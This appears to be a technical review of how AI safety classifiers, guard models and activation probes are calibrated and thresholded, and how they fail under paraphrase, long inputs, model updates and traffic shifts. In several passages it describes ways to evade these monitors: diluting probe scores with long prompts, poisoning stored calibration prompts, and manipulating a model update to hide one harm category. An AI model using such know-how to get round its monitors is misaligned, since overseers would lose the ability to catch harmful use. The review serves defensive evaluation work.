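The correction shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds. A corrected score of 0.5 corresponds to an original score of $p_0$, the guard's score for a blank prompt, so the method changes verdicts as well as confidence. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 0.5% probability of being unsafe, so after the correction it flags every prompt that originally scored above 0.005. The stricter Aegis guard, Defensive, gives a blank prompt a 70.6% probability of being unsafe, so the correction makes it more lenient.

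Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works well for prompts. It lowered the average ECE of five of the six guards that can classify prompts. But most of those guards rate a blank prompt as safe, so the correction makes them stricter, and a stricter guard automatically does better on the two sets that contain only harmful prompts. The last two columns of the table give the averages without those two sets.

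| Guard model | ECE, all seven sets | After contextual calibration | ECE, five mixed sets | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 24.1% | 18.1% | 33.7% |

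On the mixed sets, the method helped only two of the six guards. The clearest case is WildGuard, whose ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the all-harmful sets but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation set. On answers, contextual calibration worsened most guards' calibration, and MD-Judge's average ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

Batch calibration, the other label-free method in the audit, estimates a guard's bias from its average prediction over a batch of real inputs. It cannot distinguish a biased guard from a batch that contains many harmful inputs. On the HarmBench prompts, all of them harmful, it raised WildGuard's ECE from 6.3% to 30.6%. An operator who used it during a wave of attacks would make the guard more lenient.

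Temperature scaling was more dependable on answers, where it lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards. Liu and colleagues had fitted the temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that differs from most of the test data. They then tried 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix's own training data, and this smaller but matching sample calibrated Llama Guard 3 better on WildGuardMix. Its ECE on answers was 11.1% before scaling, 13.0% with the XSTest temperature and 8.6% with the temperature from the matching examples. On prompts, the corresponding figures were 20.5%, 20.4% and 16.4%.

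### Measurements from 2026

Hu's *Safety-Flag* shows how well temperature scaling can work when the data do not shift. Hu tested six general-purpose chat models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half. All six models were overconfident. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and a temperature of 9.0 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. Scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues got far smaller gains, at least partly because they fitted and tested on different datasets.

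Temperature scaling left every verdict and the ranking of items by confidence unchanged. Llama 3.1 8B, which needed a temperature of 9.0, flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after. How much human review can help depends on the ranking. When Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. For OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%, although this model had nearly the lowest ECE of the six.

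Hu also tested four dedicated guards. They averaged an ECE of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models.

*Safety Reconstructed* tries to improve the score itself. The paper's guard, LLaDA-Guard, does not predict a verdict from the text. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were labelled "unsafe" and how probable if labelled "safe". To do this it hides some of the words and predicts them from the rest, once under each label. The score is the difference in log-probability:

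$$s = \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(\text{text} \mid \text{safe})$$

The probability of harm is then $\sigma(s)$, assuming half of all items are harmful. For real traffic, an operator would have to correct this for the true base rate. By default, the guard hides three different selections of words under each label, so every item takes six passes through the model.

Across seven test sets, LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, the lowest of the 13 guards compared. Llama Guard 3 was next at 9.51%, and the largest Qwen3Guard had 13.84%. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven sets. It also had a low rate of confident errors, which the paper defines as wrong verdicts with more than 90% confidence. Its log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, was the lowest at 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B.

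LLaDA-Guard also relied less on the prompt when judging an answer. Moving the same 250 safe answers from safe prompts to unsafe ones raised the share flagged by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share hardly changed for two guards that use separate instructions for prompts and answers, so separate instructions are a simpler way to get the same benefit.

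*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on records of AI agents using tools and on cases to be judged under a policy supplied with the input. Most guards have been trained only on prompts and answers, so these formats were new to them. Every public guard in the comparison, including those built specifically for agents or custom policies, had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three new test sets.

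Pham and colleagues start from 1,000 public examples and rewrite each as a conversation, an agent's record and other formats. Training penalizes the guard when its confidence on one version of a case differs from the average probability it gives to the correct label on the other versions, and the penalty is larger when confidence is too high. On the smallest Qwen3Guard, this cut average ECE on the three new sets from 43.4% to 7.9%. Without the confidence penalty, ECE was about 30%, although F1 barely changed. On the same model, ECE was 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration. The temperature was fitted on validation examples in the training formats, so it was again applied to a different kind of data.

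The two papers report very different ECEs for Qwen3Guard. On OpenAI's moderation set, Pham and colleagues measured 4.5% for the smallest version, and *Safety Reconstructed* measured 28.8% in strict mode. Pham and colleagues probably used loose mode, since their F1 score on this set was about 13 points higher. If so, the choice of mode changed the ECE by more than most recalibration methods do.

### Public prompts and new prompts

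Guards may do well on public benchmarks because they trained on the same or similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested this by comparing ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

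These figures are overall accuracies, and about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passes nearly everything scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy is higher on the public set even if it catches attacks equally well in both. Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful prompts, so we can estimate the change for harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the 10 new harmless prompts.

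| Guard model | All public prompts right | All new prompts right | Harmful public prompts right | Harmful new prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

For Llama Guard 3, the mix accounts for essentially all of the 26-point drop. The guard was poor at catching harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did perform worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard missed about one in ten harmful prompts in the public set and about two in three in the new set.

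Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the data cannot prove it. The new prompts may also be harder than the public ones, since Young wrote them to get past guards. The new prompts are a small sample from one source, so they show that a miss rate can change drastically but do not predict the rate under the next real attack.

### Rewording a harmless prompt

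A guard should give about the same score to two texts that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* tested this by having a small language model paraphrase chatbot answers and counting how often at least one paraphrase of an answer got the opposite verdict. For all six guards, this happened with less than 1% of the answers they had confidently called safe, but with 36% to 75% of those they had confidently called unsafe.

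Some of those reversals are probably correct, because the small model that wrote the paraphrases also checked whether they kept the meaning, and it made mistakes. One accepted paraphrase changed "Don't let anyone in" to the more innocent "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The count also grows with the number of paraphrases per answer, because one reversal is enough for an answer to be counted.

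Punjabi (2026), in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, turns paraphrasing into a statistical test. The starting assumption is that a harmless prompt and its $m$ paraphrases are exchangeable, so that any one of them is equally likely to have been the version the user typed. The argument behind split conformal thresholds then applies, with paraphrases of one prompt in place of a calibration set of many prompts. A permutation test of this kind uses the p-value

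$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of paraphrases scoring at least as high as the original}}{m+1}$$

If the system flags a prompt only when $p \leq \alpha$, it flags at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless prompts. This holds for any number of paraphrases.

Punjabi audited five classifiers from five companies on 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. The prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, which collect harmless requests that look harmful, so these rates are much higher than an operator would see on ordinary traffic. The range still shows that default thresholds are not comparable across products.

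The audit also found that the p-values were far from evenly spread. The largest gap between their distribution and an even one was 0.13 to 0.28, and with 150 prompts chance would rarely produce a gap above about 0.11. If the prompts and paraphrases were exchangeable, the p-values would be evenly spread for any classifier, good or bad, apart from tied scores. The uneven spread therefore suggests that the exchangeability assumption behind the guarantee fails, perhaps because machine-written paraphrases differ in style from the originals. Punjabi instead treats the uneven spread as a fault in the classifiers.

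Punjabi's proposed remedy, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, gives each prompt its own threshold. A simpler variant uses the split conformal method. The remedy brought false positive rates to between 11% and 23%, cutting them by a factor of up to 7.7, though at least one classifier had started below that range. But on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the share detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, and four of the five classifiers ended at 10–14%. Those four flagged harmful requests about as often as harmless ones, or less often.

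The design of a per-prompt threshold probably explains this. Paraphrases of a harmful request are also harmful and also score high. If the threshold comes from those paraphrases, the original has to score higher than other versions of itself, and the harm they share doesn't help to detect it. With nine paraphrases, the original would score highest one time in ten by chance, which is close to the detection rate of the four classifiers. Llama Guard 4 kept a detection rate of 42%, which may mean that it reacts to the exact wording of well-known benchmark requests. More paraphrases would allow a stricter false positive target but would not solve the problem. They would also take a lot of compute, since a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 paraphrases of every prompt.

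The wording of a guard's own instructions can also affect its errors. Young ran five guards with seven versions of the instructions. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1 percentage point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the model switched from making mostly one kind of error to mostly the other in 4 of 12 tests. An operator who edits a guard's instructions should therefore recheck the threshold, even if the traffic has not changed.

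### Training for consistent scores

*Guarding the Meaning* also proposes a way to make guards less sensitive to wording without human labels. The guard scores all the paraphrases of an answer, the method picks one target score for the group, and training moves every paraphrase's score towards it. The results depend on how the target is chosen. When it was the mean or the median, scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy fell.

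The paper's own rule converts the safety scores to log-odds and chooses a target percentile based on their skew. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, so those outliers have little influence. If a few look much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th.

This training reduced score variation within a group by about 58% and raised accuracy on a separate, human-labelled set by about 2.5% on average. It also lowered ECE by up to 40%, although it did not target calibration. Combining it with temperature scaling gave the best results overall. One likely reason for the improvement is that the training makes scores depend less on incidental wording, which often makes a guard confident for reasons unrelated to harm.

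The paper also argues that the link runs the other way, because temperature scaling lowered the rate of reversals among answers with middling scores, from 50% to 3% for ShieldGemma. This argument does not hold, because temperature scaling changes no verdicts and so cannot remove any reversals. The rate fell because scaling pulls confident scores towards the middle, which adds many stable answers to the middling group.

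The gains in consistency carried over only partly to new styles, such as legal language or pirate talk. Reversals of "unsafe" verdicts fell for all six guards. But among answers confidently called safe, reversals became more common for three of the six, rising from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. The training and tests used ordinary rewordings of answers, not attacks. A guard can also learn to be consistently wrong. Because the training changes a guard's scores, an operator would need to choose the threshold again afterward.

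## Probes inside a model, tested on long inputs and after model changes

A probe's threshold can become wrong when prompts are much longer than those used to set it, or when the developer updates the model whose activations the probe reads. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the effect of length using probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google now uses with Gemini.

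### Choosing the threshold

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\, E_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$E_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on dataset $i$ at threshold $\tau$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The validation data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so in practice the rule minimises 50 × FPR + 5 × FNR, where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. One percentage point of false positives therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

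Because the weights apply to rates, how much a single missed attack counts relative to a single false alarm depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a missed attack counts about 100 times as much as a false alarm under the rule. If one in 10,000 is, it counts about 1,000 times as much.

Every test set came from a different distribution than the training and validation data, so that nobody could tune a threshold to the test. For example, the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, and none of the ordinary validation prompts were. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding short ones with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Other test sets contained conversations that turned malicious over several turns and attacks rewritten with publicly known jailbreaks.

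### Why length changes the score

Let $s_j$ be the probe's score for token $j$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. The main designs combine these scores in different ways:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j \qquad f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j a_j s_j}{\sum_j a_j} \qquad f_{\text{max}} = \max_j s_j$$

The attention probe computes a positive weight $a_j$ from each token's activations, so that it can concentrate on the tokens that matter.

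Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 6, and all other tokens score −4. The mean score is 4 in a prompt of 125 tokens, but −3.999 in one of 900,000 tokens. Attention weighting delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each attack token gets 100 times the weight of any other token, the attack has 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt and 1.1% in the long one, so the weighted mean falls from 5.98 to −3.89.

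The maximum stays at 6 however long the prompt is. But longer prompts set off more false alarms, as with Anthropic's answer classifier. If each harmless token independently had a probability $\varepsilon$ of scoring above the threshold, the false positive rate would be

$$\text{FPR}(n) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If tokens were independent, a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless 500-token prompts would flag 83% of harmless 900,000-token prompts. The actual increase is smaller because real tokens are not independent.

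Kramár and colleagues developed two probe designs based on the maximum. MultiMax computes several scores for each token, takes each score's maximum over the prompt and adds up the maxima. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. The rest of a long prompt cannot dilute that average, and a single odd token has less influence than under a plain maximum.

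### Results by test set

The table shows error rates at thresholds set on short prompts. AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. Here it produced a variation on MultiMax.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Red-team attacks missed |
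|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Trained with attention, used with MultiMax | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
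| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The results match the formulas. Averaging missed almost all long attacks, and taking the maximum flagged nearly half of the harmless long prompts. In Kramár and colleagues' figures, attention weighting raised no false alarms on long inputs and missed 88% of attacks, although their text says it flags too much.

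An operator could reduce the maximum probe's false alarms by using a higher threshold for longer prompts. This would help the mean probe much less, because the attack in the example above changes the average score of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001, probably less than the normal variation between harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

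Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for further experiments. Its weighted test error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. These totals seem to use a weight of 2 for missed attacks instead of the stated 5, because only 2 reproduces them from the individual rates. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, a wider gap.

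For the red-team set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as a story. An automated judge checked that each rewritten prompt still produced a harmful answer, so that classifiers weren't penalized for passing requests that the rewriting had made harmless. Among classifiers that flagged less than 2% of long ordinary prompts, Flash missed the fewest attacks, about one in five. The rolling attention probe missed more than two in five.

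The researchers call this adaptive red teaming, but in the final version the attacking model makes one attempt per attack and gets no feedback. In an earlier version, it had up to ten turns and feedback on whether each attempt had worked, but independent repeats of the first attempt succeeded more often. A real attacker can keep trying, so the miss rates in the table probably understate the risk.

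The threshold strongly affects these figures. When the researchers used a weight of 1 for missed attacks, the rolling attention design flagged 0.2% of short ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 70% of the red-team attacks.

### Sending uncertain prompts to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes in a two-threshold cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that probes work well as a first stage (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*).

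To choose the two thresholds, the DeepMind researchers start with a system that sends every validation prompt to the language model. They then let the probe pass the $k$ lowest-scoring prompts, which changes the total error by

$$L(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(\ell^{(i)}_{\text{pass}} - \ell^{(i)}_{\text{LLM}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{(i)}_{\text{pass}}$ is the weighted loss if prompt $i$ passes, and $\ell^{(i)}_{\text{LLM}}$ is the loss if the language model classifies it. A similar sum covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe flags. The two sums are independent as long as the groups do not overlap, so the researchers can extend whichever group adds less error per language-model call saved. The added error can be negative, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

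The best cascade of the rolling attention probe and Flash had a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that it sent 8% of prompts to Flash and in another that it sent about 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These results are very uncertain because most confidence intervals overlap and the researchers used the test data to pick the best operating point.

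A cascade corrects the probe's errors only when the probe's scores fall between its thresholds. An attack that the probe scores very low never reaches the language model. Long prompts and model updates can therefore make the cascade less reliable by causing the probe to give wrong scores outside the thresholds.

### Simulated drift in embeddings

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of failure. They trained a logistic classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, here the activations at a text's last token, scaled to length 1. They then added random noise to the test embeddings, rescaled them to length 1 and ran the unchanged classifier on them.

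Noise of size $\sigma = 0.02$ reduced the AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Mean confidence fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the largest noise level. An operator who monitored only average confidence could easily miss this drop in accuracy, and in a cascade many of the errors would bypass the language model.

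The perturbation is much larger than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about 1°, but in their main formula $\sigma$ is the noise in each coordinate, and the smaller of their two models has $d = 896$ coordinates. The length of the noise vector and the resulting angle are therefore about

$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60, \qquad \theta \approx \arctan(0.60) \approx 31^\circ$$

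The 1° figure fits only a variant that adds the same vector, of length 0.02, to every embedding. That variant should hardly change the AUC, because it shifts every score of a linear classifier by the same amount, apart from a small rescaling effect. But the paper reports a collapse for this variant too, which is hard to reconcile with its formula.

Sahoo and colleagues did not test any real model update. They say that real updates may behave differently and that the typical size of real drift is unknown. Random noise destroys information because it moves each text in its own direction. An update applies the same new weights to every text, so its effects are more systematic and easier to correct.

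### What real updates do

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares base models with versions trained further on instructions or on another model's outputs. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC of the old probe changed by no more than about 0.03, so a large rotation need not ruin a probe. These angles are only roughly comparable with the 31° above, because they measure the rotation of a direction in the model rather than the movement of single embeddings.

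Some types of model update degrade probes far more often than others. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of safety probe on two models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with small sets of added weights did so in 43% to 54%. Probes that detect personal information degraded most, and probes for harmful prompts had a drop that large in 36% of cases across all updates.

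The information that the probes detect usually survived the model update. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

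A probe's threshold can stop working after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later public version. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, while AUC never changed by more than 0.006.

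| Update | False positive rate | Attacks detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 1.0% → 15.1% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell by about 95% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Eight of the eleven failures were in a group of nine tests that all started from a base model, and most of these updates turned the base model into a chatbot. An operator's routine updates look more like the other group, where three of nine tests failed, but the groups also differed in how the probe read the prompt. Comparing activations directly is not a reliable check for such failures. The activations of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on a standard similarity measure, yet the probe's false positive rate more than tripled between the two models.

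Most of the change came from a shift and a stretch of the scores. If harmless prompts had mean score $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, an old score $s$ becomes roughly

$$s' = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

In the second group of tests, this formula gave the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 comparisons, and in 77% of the 22 comparisons where the rate had clearly changed. Because this map is increasing, a new threshold can correct the false positive rate.

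### Resetting the threshold after an update

The operator can run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose a new threshold from their scores. In the nine tests that started from base models, this brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target, with no new labels. It did not always restore detection. After the first Mistral update in the table, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1%, mostly because the probe flagged more prompts of every kind. Resetting the threshold lowered that share to 35.1%.

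An operator who repairs the activations with Duan's map still has to check the threshold. Shire and Kim found that one version of such a map left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13.

The number of stored prompts needed depends on the target false positive rate, $\alpha$. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest of $n$ independent scores from harmless prompts, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ is at most $(1-\alpha)^n$. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that keeping this probability below 5% requires 59 prompts for a 5% target. By the same formula, a 0.1% target requires 2,995. More prompts do not help if they no longer resemble real traffic.

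Using live traffic instead of stored prompts to reset the threshold is risky. Shire and Kim tried resetting it to keep the flag rate on traffic unchanged. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% during the update, detection fell to between 21% and 32%, because the additional harmful prompts pushed the threshold up.

Stored prompts also need protection from tampering. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so adding ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set pushes the threshold above every harmless score. After the threshold was reset this way, the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

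The operator also needs labelled prompts from each category of harm to check detection. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants to hide one type of harm. In one of three categories, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten percentage points without triggering the checks on AUC and the estimated false positive rate. Testing on labelled harmful prompts that the attacker had not seen revealed all three attacks.

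## Anthropic's refusal classifiers from 2025 to Fable 5

A company that runs classifiers on live traffic usually changes several things at once, whereas experiments on probes and guard models can change one at a time. Between generations of classifiers, Anthropic has changed the threshold, the policy that defines harmful content and the training, often all together. It has also changed the unit it reports results in, from conversations in 2025 to queries in January 2026 and sessions in June 2026.

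### The 2025 system and its 0.38%

Sharma and colleagues describe three versions of Anthropic's refusal classifier. Anthropic built the first for a contest in which outsiders tried to jailbreak it, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% there. A third version, whose policy covered only chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate.

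For the improved version, Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, made the training data more varied, switched to a smaller model and reset the thresholds. The drop from 44% to 1.74% therefore has no single cause. The second and third versions used the same method with different policies, so policy probably explains most of the difference between them.

The 0.38% is the increase in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate when Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers, measured on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. This amounts to about 19 more refusals, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. Cunningham and colleagues later cite the figure as a refusal rate, but the full refusal rate was higher because Claude also refuses some requests without a classifier. The classifiers' flag rate may have been higher too, since flagging a conversation that Claude would have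 refused anyway doesn't add to the increase.

This system had one threshold for prompts and another for answers. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the pair that blocked the most jailbreak attempts within three limits:

$$\max_{\tau_{\text{in}},\,\tau_{\text{out}}} \text{TPR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta\text{FPR}_{\text{multi}} \leq 0.5\%, \quad \text{FPR}_{\text{single}} \leq 5\%, \quad \Delta\text{FPR}_{\text{OR}} \leq 5\%$$

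TPR is the share of jailbreak attempts blocked, and Δ marks an increase over the unguarded model. The first limit applies to multi-turn WildChat conversations, the second to single-turn ones, and the third to OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. The resulting system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Those attempts were systematic variations on ten questions about chemical weapons, so this result does not show how much real misuse gets through.

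The harmless training examples came from contractors rather than real traffic, which is one possible source of distribution shift. False positives did rise more on chemistry questions than on traffic overall.

### Setting thresholds on WildChat

By January 2026, Anthropic had replaced the three limits with one target, a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on the same data are easier to compare, because none can catch more attacks simply by refusing more. The rate counts all refusals, including any that were deserved.

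The first stage of a cascade needs a different threshold rule. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of stored attacks from red-teamers, the people Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks. At that threshold, the first stage sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The second stage, run alone at its own threshold, flagged 0.1% of WildChat. The cascade refuses only what both stages flag, so it cannot refuse more than 0.1% of WildChat.

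In the final version, a probe is the first stage and a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 is the second. For exchanges that the probe escalates, the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −2 give a combined score of 1.3, so a high probe score can outweigh a second-stage score on the "harmless" side. Cunningham and colleagues do not report this version's thresholds or the target used to set them.

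The table compares the four systems in the paper. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
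| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

### Why production rates missed the target

The first two systems in the table both had a target refusal rate of 0.1%, or 1,000 refusals per million queries. In production, the older design refused about 730 per million and the exchange classifier about 380. High scores were therefore rarer in Anthropic's traffic than in WildChat, the public data used to set the thresholds. If Anthropic considered 0.1% acceptable, it could have lowered both thresholds and caught more attacks.

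The false positive rate can't be calculated from the gap, because nobody has published how many of the refused queries were harmful. The gap also doesn't prove that the exchange classifier makes fewer mistakes than the older design. The production rates come from the first week after each system's deployment, so the two systems handled different traffic, and a system can refuse less because its users make fewer dangerous requests. In the red-team tests, the two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

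Cunningham and colleagues present their refusal rate of 0.05% as a large improvement on the 0.38% from 2025. Most of that drop came before they added the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe, because their own version of the older design, with its threshold set on WildChat, refused only 0.073%. The stricter target is a likely cause, since the 2025 rule allowed an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The change of unit also matters, because a conversation contains several queries, any of which could be refused. The final version refused slightly more than the two systems just before it. Its clearest advantage is that it uses about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier.

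A classifier can also meet an overall target while flagging a high share of requests in one part of the traffic. With thresholds set to the same 0.1% on WildChat, the probe by itself flagged more benign scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did.

### A month of shadow deployment

Anthropic tested the final version in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores live traffic but its verdicts do not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them. The full system flagged 0.05% of all queries.

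A shadow deployment measures the flag rate on real traffic before a bad threshold can affect users. It also lets the model finish its answers, so reviewers can check whether flagged exchanges were harmful, but the paper reports no such review. A shadow deployment cannot measure how people react to being blocked. Ordinary users rephrase their requests, and attackers learn from each refusal. The monthly average could also hide a rise or fall in the flag rate during the month.

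The red-team results come closest to a miss rate, but they count successful attack strategies, not the share of harmful queries that got through. They also rest on very few events. If the final version had been as vulnerable per query as the older design, testers would have had about a one-in-nine chance of finding at most one vulnerability. In a separate test on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, the best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. The red-teamers had not aimed those attacks at that probe, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

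### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes cyber safeguards with the same basic design, a probe followed by a fine-tuned classifier. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on frontier AI development. A flagged request usually goes to an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. Developers who use the API get a refusal unless they set up this fallback themselves.

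Anthropic changed the policy, training and thresholds together at launch. Earlier biology classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons, while the new policy sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic trained new classifiers for this wider scope and tuned them conservatively. According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch sooner.

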